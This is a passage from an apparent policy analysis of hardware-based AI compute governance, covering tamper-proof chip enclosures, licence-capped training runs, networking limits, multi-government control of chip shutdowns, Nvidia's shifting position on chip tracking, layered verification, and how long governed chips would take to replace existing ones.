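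Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a mesh of fine conductors in the walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties, which sensors detect, and a battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power. An enclosure used only to verify past work just has to show an inspector signs of damage, but one used to enforce future limits has to disable the chip before an attacker reaches the guarantee processor.

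The enclosure could blow fuses inside the chip or destroy it with a surge of electricity from a set of capacitors. Designers have to build the fuses into the chip, but could add the capacitors to an existing chip. A more experimental option is to coat the chip with nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy it.

Companies already sell sealed devices of this kind for protecting cryptographic keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four with the highest rating under the relevant US standard, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. They still think governments could probably defeat the best current enclosures, so the memo's condition that nobody can bypass the check cannot yet be met against states. The cost of defeating each chip is a more useful measure, but Petrie and Aarne say it is hard to estimate.

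AI chips are also hard to seal because a B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through the enclosure. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but some of the chips inside would fail, and opening it for repairs would weaken the security. The owner might have to install spare chips and leave the broken ones in place.

Petrie and Aarne think outside companies might be able to add a version of FlexHEG to existing machines by replacing the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards. The card could not monitor traffic that didn't pass through it, such as data moving directly between chips in one rack, so the enclosure would have to surround all of those chips.

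### Capping a whole training run

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes using such hardware limits as part of a global "pause button". An international body or a group of governments would set a ceiling on training compute and give each chip a share of it. If a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP were shared among 100,000 H100s and the body stopped issuing licences, every chip would run out within about a month of steady use, unless its owner had saved some licences.

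A limit on each chip does not automatically limit a training run, though. A developer could use its full allowance, save the unfinished model and apply for licences for a "new" run that started from the saved copy. Three such runs would produce a model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. The developer could also divide the work between clusters that each appeared to be within the limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls this problem task splitting and suggests addressing it with central licence servers and limits on cluster size.

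FlexHEG would address the problem by attaching a record of past work to the data. Each guarantee processor would keep a list of the chips that had contributed to its data, with the number of operations each had done. When data arrived from another chip, the processor would compare the two lists and keep the higher figure for each chip.

This avoids the double counting described earlier. If two chips each did two units of work and then exchanged results, both lists would show 2 for each chip, a correct total of 4. A processor whose total passed the ceiling could then stop the run.

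Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. At 100 gigabytes a second, the speed of a fast network card, sending it would take 0.3 milliseconds. That delay would hardly matter once per training step, but chips may exchange many small messages in each step, so the system might have to combine the figures for groups of chips to keep the lists short.

A developer could still escape the count by copying a model onto an ordinary drive and later loading it back as "data". Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to vouch for outside data, or the chips to wait before using it. They calculate that with a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP and a wait of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. A wait of a few seconds might hinder clusters secretly training the same model simultaneously.

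The chips would also have to accept small amounts of unexplained data, such as users' questions, and keep a running total. A model with 1.4 trillion parameters takes 2.8 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a limit well below that would catch a direct copy of the model. Text that another AI model had written for a new model to imitate would be much harder to catch, because a billion words fit into several gigabytes. A three-month wait would also rule out live web searches during reinforcement learning, so the rule would probably need exceptions, which developers could exploit.

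### Limits on the links between chips

Another way to cap a training run is to limit how many chips can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe a "fixed set", a group of chips, or pod, that can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with chips outside. They also describe an adjustable cap, where each chip would check the identity of the chips it connected to, and a regulator could sign a change to the number allowed. A fixed set would be simpler, but it is unclear how an owner could securely replace a broken chip.

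Ansari reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte a second between chips in different pods. An H100's direct links to nearby chips carry 900 gigabytes a second. If 100,000 H100s in pods of 256 were training a model with 1.4 trillion parameters, each pod would have to send 2.8 terabytes of updates at every step. Sending them at 1 gigabyte a second for each chip would take about 11 seconds. If each step covered 60 million tokens, the calculation would take about 13 seconds at 40% utilisation, so the limit could nearly double the training time.

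New training methods make the limit much less effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites a 2025 Google DeepMind result in which researchers trained comparable models with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. In the example above, that would cut the average delay to about a tenth of a second per step. Ansari adds that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but a pod also has far more bandwidth than a home connection.

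Networking limits might be easy to evade even without these methods. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a developer could tamper with only a few chips and use them to pass combined updates between pods, whereas beating a licence system could require tampering with every chip. They also expect training across distant sites to affect licences less than it affects networking limits, since a chip uses up its allowance wherever the chips it works with are located. Networking limits could therefore supplement a compute cap, but they look like a poor substitute for one.

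### Who could switch the chips off

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is that it would let one country shut down other countries' chips, which many countries would find unacceptable. A government that bought licensed chips would have to worry that the licensing country might use them as leverage in an unrelated trade dispute. Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about suspected remote controls.

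The usual reply is to adapt Aguirre's idea of requiring several signatures, with governments as the signers. If k of n governments have to sign a licence, any n − k + 1 of them can block it by refusing. With only the United States and China, requiring both signatures would let either shut down the other's chips, while requiring one would let each license its own chips and so restrain neither. A larger group allows a compromise. If five of nine governments had to sign, five would have to refuse before anyone's chips stopped. A country with few allies in the group might still prefer to buy unlicensed chips.

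Standing rules would reduce this leverage further. Under FlexHEG, chips could keep running as long as they followed an agreed rule, and governments would need to sign only to change it. If governments failed to agree on a change, the old rule would stay in force and the chips would keep working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the ARIA study, distinguishes agreements based on rulesets from discretionary enforcement, which could supplement them.

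However, standing rules also remove the automatic stop that expiring licences provide. If a developer discovered that a common training method was dangerous, chips under a standing rule would keep running unless enough governments agreed to stop them, whereas chips with expiring licences would stop unless enough governments approved more work. Rivals negotiating a treaty may have to accept the slower response, because neither side is likely to buy chips that the other can turn off by withholding approval.

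Petrie and Aarne suggest different majorities for different changes. Adjusting the compute ceiling within an agreed range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole program would need a larger one. An update could also change who votes on future updates, so the power to make that change would need the strongest protection. Ansari's open questions about shared control include what should happen when a government does not answer a request in time.

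Buyers also need to know that the hardware has no hidden controls. Under the FlexHEG proposal, the guarantee processor's design would be public so that outsiders could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Security blocks would be harder to check because they are spread through a chip, and the chip's maker keeps its design secret. Buyers can learn from an open design who holds the keys, but not how the holders will use them.

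Putting one processor in charge of each chip also creates a single point of failure, as Ansari notes. A fault could stop an expensive chip from working, and a successful attack could remove every restriction on it.

The guarantee processor could also slow the chip down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's direct links would take about 3% of its computing power or the equivalent in extra circuits. Encrypting traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%, but covering the chip's memory as well would take about 11%. Newer Nvidia chips already encrypt their direct links, so they already include some of this overhead. Ansari found no published measurement of the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a second processor.

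Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers could bear an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from leadership. At about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s cost $3.1 billion, so an extra 2% would be about $60 million and an extra 20% about $600 million.

### What exists in 2026

Parts of these systems already exist. Intel, for example, charges customers to unlock features in its processors. FlexHEG researchers have built a prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing software that produces signed records of how a developer trained a model. Programmers can use this kind of software to develop FlexHEG's rule checks before the hardware is ready, but it cannot stop a developer from running a different program.

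The complete designs are much less developed. In April 2026 Ansari rated embedded off-switches and FlexHEG as still needing research and development, citing an earlier review that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Ansari rated shared control of training runs, which also had no prototype, as speculative. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and limited to simpler rules.

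Firmware licensing could probably be introduced first. Petrie thinks it would be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put on some of its products in 2021, because the chip would not have to distinguish between types of work. But outsiders could not install a licensing system on Nvidia's chips without the company's signature.

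## What chip makers would have to do, and whether they would

A regulator that wanted all three stages would need several things that only the chip industry can supply. These include Nvidia's signature, production counts from manufacturers such as TSMC and, for some designs, sealed machines from server makers such as Dell. The companies would probably divide the work according to their existing roles, though the details would vary from chip to chip.

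| | Chip designer (such as Nvidia) | Manufacturer (usually TSMC) | Server maker (such as Dell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Record each chip's serial number and first buyer | Count the chips made for each designer | Record which chips went into each server and who bought it |
| Attestation | Design the root of trust, sign firmware, certify each chip's key and run the checking service | Make the security circuits, and possibly host the equipment that writes the keys | Install approved firmware and secure the server's other parts |
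| Hardware enforcement | Add a meter and a licence check, in firmware or new circuits | Make the new circuits and fuses | Build and repair sealed enclosures, if the design needs them |

Reporting requires little new work from chip makers, because they already need most of the records for invoices and warranties. They might object to sharing those records, though. TSMC's counts would reveal how many chips each of its customers planned to sell, so a registry like Belfield's would have to keep the counts confidential.

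For attestation, someone has to write a secret key into every chip without letting it leak. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that in 2020 the chip maker Infineon looked into programming and testing chips in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor, and found that this would add $3 to a $2 microcontroller. Infineon chose instead to put a key into each chip at its own factory, so that buyers can check where the chip came from, whoever has handled it since. Even a hundred times that $3 increase would add only about 1% to the price of an H100, which is about $31,000.

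The designer also has to keep the checking service running for as long as anyone relies on the chips, and cancel the certificate of any chip whose keys leak. Maarten Bron of Keysight, a test equipment company, warns in the same article that someone could extract keys from retired hardware and use them to give another chip a false identity. Designers would therefore need to know which chips their customers had retired.

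Enforcement needs the most engineering, but chip designers could buy some of it. Rambus makes security processors that can exchange authenticated messages with outside servers. Scott Best of Rambus describes using them at start-up to check a chip's rough location before it runs, based on how quickly servers such as Google's reply. Without authentication, the owner of a private data centre could set up local machines that impersonated those servers, and their quick replies would make the chip appear to be near the real ones.

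TSMC would mostly make what the designers specified. It could also help enforce a design rule by refusing to make advanced AI chips that lack the required circuits, and most designers would have no other manufacturer to use.

### Which makers a US rule would miss

Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's much of the rest. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in selling AI chips, is far smaller. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, which would be about 2% of the world's new AI compute if Nvidia's share has held.

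Four of these five designers are American, so Congress could regulate the companies behind nearly all of the world's new AI compute. The Chip Security Act would cover much less because it applies only to exports. Google and Amazon keep most of their chips and rent out time on them, so a registry based on sales would miss most of their chips.

A US rule would not bind Huawei or smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon. Transformer described reported efforts in 2025 to triple China's AI chip production within a year. A count that left out Chinese designers' chips would miss a small share of the world's compute but a large share of the compute in China, where Huawei already supplies more than Nvidia.

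### Nvidia in 2025

Foster, who was planning a tracking bill, told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the necessary technology was already built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location checks for advanced chips.

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company was planning to sell in China. It demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents, Fortune (2025) reported. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The maturity of these technologies had been used to argue that the bill was practical, but it now also gave buyers a reason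 to avoid the chips.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded within a week, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In his post for Nvidia, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He points out that hospitals use the chips in CT scanners and air traffic controllers use them in radar systems, so a faulty or hijacked shutdown control could do serious harm.

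This objection is reasonable for remote shutdown but weak for location checks. The post criticises controls that could disable a chip "without user knowledge and consent". A location check that uses a timed signal does not disable anything, and Transformer notes that it needs neither a kill switch nor a back door. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees remote shutdown and location checks as the same commercial problem, because either could make foreign customers trust its products less.

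In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in, but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives this account, based on an MIT Technology Review article. The software was optional, so a customer smuggling chips would presumably have opted out.

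### From "potentially infeasible" to a requirement

The industry said publicly that compulsory tracking needed much more study. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology lobby group TechNet and others called the bill's tracking rules "burdensome" and asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated. The association's "potentially infeasible" letter followed in March 2026.

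The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says trade associations also wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. It calls this a Catch-22, since nobody can validate the technology at that scale without deploying it. A pilot in one region would avoid this problem by testing the checks on many thousands of chips without committing every exporter to them.

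On 12 November 2026, MIT Technology Review published Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia. Foster recalled that the company reacted to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but said its representatives "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

The story therefore depends on one of the bill's sponsors. It is still easy to believe, because Fleet Intelligence could already show which country a chip was in, and the campaign group quotes Nvidia as calling software location checks "technically feasible to develop". However, even if Nvidia can build a tracking system, a determined smuggler might still evade it.

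Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Foster will introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced AI chips. A chip could not connect until someone had verified its licence. The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act left out, and would be much harder for Nvidia to accept.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day the article appeared. His resignation followed reports about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation over alleged chip smuggling. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned.

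On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. The software would verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia would also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

A small program on the customer's server collects data on the chips' health, integrity and inventory, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Fleet Intelligence combines this data with communication delays and other measurements to estimate where the chips are. This method resembles the timed signals that supporters of the Chip Security Act favour. Nvidia was requiring some customers to use this tracking eight months after its trade association called compulsory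 tracking potentially infeasible.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 chips. Even if all of these were B200s, they would amount to only about 230,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts the world total at about 15 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Nvidia had supplied at least 60% of that, or 9 million, so Fleet Intelligence still covers under 3% of Nvidia's compute. The new requirement also leaves out the distributors and small resellers through which many smuggled chips pass.

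### Cloud checks and the Senate hearing

Nvidia's announcement also covered remote access. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad, a practice that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes. The rules require companies to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

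Nvidia said it would implement the rules worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to give them a firmer legal basis. The rules address a gap in location checks, but they will work only if cloud companies find out who their customers really are, which hardware attestation cannot establish.

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked in his opening statement whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of having spent years raising profits at the expense of national security. Huang told Scott he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate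 scrutiny over AI and national security*). As recently as October, Nvidia had called diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the compute China already had.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a use Nvidia had declined to discuss directly in October. He also wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone and that the government would have to help.

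Huang is right about that. Nvidia can detect that a chip has stopped responding, but it cannot search a warehouse in Malaysia or arrest anyone. Still, his statement makes the company's earlier caution about tracking harder to defend on technical grounds. Nvidia changed course within weeks, while Congress was investigating it and preparing to legislate, and the technology had not changed much.

The change so far concerns where chips are and who rents them. Nvidia would have to write new firmware to produce signed compute totals. Operating licences would require it to accept the kind of control Reber rejects in his post.

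### What chip makers stand to gain and lose

Some of these features make business sense anyway. Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips to protect them against theft and other security breaches (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Buyers also want proof that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. Nvidia has already built attestation hardware to meet customers' demand for privacy, and a regulator could use it too.

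At least one supplier also sees tracking as a way to win export approval. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that supplies Nvidia hardware and has a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin that the November rules had put honest, vetted customers through "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped those customers get approval. This is some evidence against the fear that foreign buyers will reject tracked chips, although an American supplier may mind tracking less than a foreign government would.

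The strongest commercial reason for resisting is distrust abroad, which China showed when it summoned Nvidia. Nvidia had not agreed to add anything to the H20, but it still had to answer China's questions because American politicians were discussing tracking. Publicly admitting that tracking was easy would have made it harder to answer them, which may be why Foster heard that only in private.

Tracking also creates legal risk, because Nvidia's responsibility after a resale depends largely on what it knew. In carefully worded testimony, Huang said he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed was diverting" them to China. Regular location reports would make it harder for Nvidia to say that it did not know. Nvidia might also lose some sales, because smugglers' suppliers buy its chips.

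The engineering effort depends on the feature. Transformer cites an estimate that location checks could be ready in as little as six months, while major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two to three years. Remote shutdown would add the risks of misuse and attack, which Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress also raised with Semiconductor Engineering.

A rule that applied to both Nvidia and AMD would remove one reason not to add the features, because neither could win the other's customers by leaving them out. Huawei could still compete by doing so. Chip makers will therefore probably accept reporting and location checks when the alternative is losing export licences, and attestation where customers also want it. They are unlikely to add operating licences unless the law requires it.

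### Whoever holds the keys

Even if chip makers cooperated, the evidence would depend on private keys they hold. Nvidia uses one private key to certify that a chip is genuine and another to sign firmware. Anyone with the certification key could certify a key kept on an ordinary computer, which could then produce valid attestation reports for a chip that did not exist. Anyone with the firmware key could sign firmware that gave false readings.

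For the run of 3.5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, firmware that divided every reading by four would lower the signed total to 0.9×10^26, just below a threshold of 10^26. The attestation report would include the false firmware's fingerprint, but Nvidia also keeps the list of approved versions and could add the false one to it. A regulator would need to keep its own list and inspect each version's source code before approving it.

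Rival governments would have the most trouble trusting chip makers' reports. China would have to believe that the US government had not ordered Nvidia to understate American training runs, and the United States would have to believe that China had not ordered Huawei to understate Chinese ones. Each government would be relying on a company that the other could secretly pressure, and neither could tell a false report from a true one by reading it.

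Even within one country, the company that makes the chips may be the one being overseen. Google designs chips and trains its own models on them. If Google holds the keys that sign its compute total, that total is still Google's own statement, however good the cryptography. An outside body could certify the chips' keys and approve the firmware instead, but it would need engineers who understand Google's hardware and don't work for Google.

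### Six ways to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, argues that no agreement should depend on the chips alone. It draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to describe six largely independent layers of verification for large projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

1. Security features in the chips record traces of what the chips do.
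2. Network taps, which are separate devices that both sides have vetted, intercept data passing between chips and look for anything that does not match the declared work.
3. Analog sensors measure quantities such as power use. Analysts then check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing.
4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations through confidential channels.
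5. Interviewers question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence agencies gather their own evidence, from human sources, intercepted communications and computer systems.

Only the first layer depends directly on the chip maker's keys. In the example of the false firmware, the signed readings would show 10% utilisation when the true figure was 40%. A power meter would show the chips drawing more electricity than they should need at 10%. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared job on a cluster they trusted and find that it took far less computing than the developer's chips had evidently done.

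The developer might blame inefficient software. To rule that out, inspectors would need good estimates of how efficiently the cluster could have done the job and how much power it should have used. Baker and colleagues list producing such estimates among the unsolved research problems.

Companies could add some types of network tap to existing hardware, but Nvidia's B200 and later chips encrypt the links between them. A tap on those links would collect unreadable data unless the chips supplied the encryption keys, so another company building taps for the newest machines would probably need Nvidia's help.

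Several imperfect layers can be much better than one. If each of six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, the chance of all six missing it would be one in 64. In practice, some failures would be related. For example, a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. If the three layers that rely on people always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would rise to one in 16.

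Taps and sensors can only monitor data centres that inspectors know about, so finding secret ones would depend more on staff, intelligence agencies and sales records.

This monitoring could be abused. Baker and colleagues warn that it could expose trade secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit it to large-scale computing. If a monitoring tool could also switch chips off, they would require several parties to approve any action.

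### What nobody has built yet

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, because governments have used similar methods before. But nobody knows how well they would work. A secret project run by a few loyal staff might produce no whistleblowers, and a trained official might lie convincingly in an interview.

Baker and colleagues judged in July 2025 that a determined state could probably still get around the technical layers. For the chips, researchers need a way to confirm what code and data a chip is using, even when its owner tries to disguise them. They also need a way to scan a finished chip and check that its circuits match the published design. Such a scan would help expose a hidden back door, but not a stolen signing key. Chip designers would then have to adopt open, well-tested security circuits in their leading products, which only they can do.

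Network taps need suitable devices, and software that can determine from the intercepted data whether a cluster did only its declared work. Analog sensors need tamper-proof enclosures, and tests that can detect fake data a developer has designed to pass a partial rerun. Both approaches also need small trusted clusters for the analysis. Someone has to supply the chips for these clusters, so the problem of trusting the supplier remains, but on a smaller scale. It is easier to manage because both governments could guard one room of machines and keep it disconnected from outside networks.

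Much of this work could start without a treaty or a new chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes, defence research agencies and philanthropists could fund it, and that companies could volunteer for pilots. Nvidia could lend a few racks and the engineers who understand them, then let outside teams try to falsify the readings. That would be a much smaller commitment for the company than a licence check on every chip it sells.

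## How long governed chips would take to replace the rest

A governed chip can provide an authority with signed evidence of its work or operate within limits the authority sets. Even if every chip designer agreed tomorrow to build these controls, the work would take years, and the companies would presumably keep selling ordinary chips in the meantime. How soon governed chips would provide most of the world's computing power depends on how ready the technology is and how quickly the computing power of new chips exceeds that of the old ones.

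### Ansari's readiness ratings

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Several received more than one rating because their simple versions are further along than their secure ones.

| Level | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud usage records; workload classification with cooperative customers; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspections; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; compute licensing based on reports; limits on chipmaking equipment |
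| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; location checks by software; chip registries; attestation with commercial chips; outside limits on cluster size; full control of chip production |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip compute meters; workload attestation fit for regulators; proof of training; FlexHEG; attestation that resists states; off-switches; remote disablement; licences that hardware enforces |
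| Speculative | A concept only | Approval of training runs by several parties; networking limits inside chips; remote disablement, as a political matter |

These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects could be further along. Some already look dated. The workload attestation rating partly reflects Nvidia's old one-chip limit, and Nvidia now plans to require location checks from some customers.

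Ansari then asked which mechanisms suit which kind of agreement. A domestic regulator can manage mostly with the first two levels. A treaty with its own verification body would rely on physical inspections, supply chain controls and four mechanisms that still need research and development: on-chip meters, proof of training, FlexHEG and off-switches. So the mechanisms that rival states most need are mostly the least mature. Inspections are the main exception because they are ready now, although they take a lot of staff and cannot monitor chips continuously. Their readiness is a point in favour of MIRI's plan, which sends in inspectors before secure chips exist.

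### Firmware, retrofits and new designs

The best-known estimate of the development time comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security report by Aarne, Fist and Withers. They thought leading chip firms could make on-chip controls secure enough in 18 months to four years. According to Ansari, they allowed four more years for the controls to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

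If the firms had started in January 2024, they would have finished between mid-2029 and the start of 2032. A later blog post, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, calls this the best expert forecast its author found, but points out that chip companies have not led the work on tamper-proofing. If they start in January 2027, the same estimate has them finishing between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

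In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne guessed that designers would need one to four years to add the controls to all leading chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they added 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work by the chip makers. This is close to the 2024 estimate, but the two aren't independent, since Aarne worked on both.

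Those figures are for controls built into a new chip design. Firmware updates and retrofits change existing chips, so there is no need to wait for old chips to fall out of use. Petrie and Aarne thought a major outside project could deploy FlexHEG this way in two to four years if integration proved easy. A basic licence check in firmware might take only a year, but Petrie's security blocks would require a new generation of chips.

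CNAS proposes starting with the quick options. Exported chips would get firmware licences. Later devices would be built to reveal tampering, so that occasional inspections could catch it, and hardened chips would eventually make inspections less necessary.

The engineering doesn't look enormous. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the main parts of FlexHEG add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. According to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, Nvidia and AMD have tens of thousands of employees, and designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer. Closed designs, security testing and product cycles probably contribute more to the delay than a shortage of engineers. Some parts may be harder than they look. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per security block leaves enough room for defences against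 someone who disturbs the chip's voltage or reads its secrets from its power use.

### The replacement arithmetic

Once every new chip is governed, growth in sales quickly reduces the old chips' share. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth is steady and nobody retires any chips, total capacity also grows 2.5-fold a year, so:

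old chips' share after t years = 1 ÷ 2.5^t

The last column of the table uses the same starting stock but assumes that sales stop growing on the start date.

| Years after the start | Old share if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Old share if sales stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 4 | 3% | 21% |

The steady-growth assumption fits recent data quite well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would leave the old chips with 38% of the total. But growth may not stay steady. Sales growth has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Petrie and Aarne are unsure that growth can continue past 2030, when AI chips would start to need a significant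 fraction of the world's electricity.

The biggest developers would turn over their chips faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, old chips would make up a quarter of its capacity after one year and 6% after two.

This calculation starts when the last ungoverned chip leaves the factory, which could be well after the first governed one goes on sale. Chip designers keep selling an old generation for a while after launching the next. Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations tend to fall below half of the company's total installed computing power only around four years after their introduction. A law could shorten the overlap by banning sales of ungoverned chips from a fixed date.

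The calculation also assumes that the rule covers every maker. If a tenth of new computing power escaped it, ungoverned chips would still make up 12% of the total after four years, and their combined capacity would be almost five times what it was at the start. This could happen if Huawei did not take part, or if the rule applied only to chips that companies sell, which would miss many of Google's. Google's chips alone are a large gap, since Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

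### The old chips keep working

The old chips' share of world capacity falls only because the total grows, while their own capacity stays the same. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would bring that to about 38 million in January 2027. If every chip made after that were governed, the 38 million would be 3% of world capacity by January 2031. Someone with 1% of them could still perform 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's cap, in about 11 weeks at 40% utilisation.

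They could also do more with it, because algorithms will have improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a training run on those chips in 2031 would match a run that used 81 times as much compute with 2027 methods.

Rapid growth in the stock of chips speeds up replacement, but it also means that a delay leaves many more ungoverned chips. Three years of 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies the stock by about 16, so a start in January 2030 would leave almost 600 million ungoverned H100-equivalents instead of 38 million. If sales stayed flat, the same delay would multiply the stock by less than four. With slower growth, a delay would therefore add fewer ungoverned chips, but the old chips would stay important for longer.

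How much the old chips matter depends on the purpose of the controls. They would be a fairly small problem for Belfield's agreement, because a country that had nothing newer would probably fall behind the frontier. MIRI's agreement depends on limiting the absolute amount of unmonitored compute, and 38 million H100-equivalents is far more than it would allow.

A global average is also a poor guide to any one country. If members refuse to sell governed chips to a country, governed chips will not replace its old ones, however fast the world total grows. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne think retrofits may be especially important for countries that cannot buy the newest Nvidia chips.

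Old chips are also good enough for work that needs little computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues for chip-level controls as an alternative to restricting openly released models, and lists old hardware among the problems of the transition. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, for under 20 cents, weakened a model's safety training. Chips without controls could keep running this kind of fine-tuning long after they had become useless for frontier training.

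### Hardware schedules and AI forecasts

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. It will miss that 2027 target. If chip makers begin serious work in January 2027, it would be ready between autumn 2030 and late 2034, based on their estimate for new designs.

Some forecasters expect the most important developments in AI well before then. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If so, new chip designs would come about three years too late at best, and retrofits that took two to four years would also be late. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher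 Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That is a later milestone, but it would leave at least five years to spare.

If the AI Futures Project is right, only controls that work on existing chips have much chance of being ready in time, which means reporting, inspections and perhaps simple firmware licences. AI might speed up chip design too, but factories would still have to make the chips and owners would have to install them. A deliberate slowdown would help more, and Aguirre and MIRI would both restrict training before the secure hardware is ready, which makes their plans less dependent on the hardware schedule.

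CNAS suggests another way to save time: building the security features into chips early and leaving them unused until governments need them. Chips sold during the negotiations would then not add to the ungoverned stock. The US government could promise chip firms access to export markets in return for doing this work.

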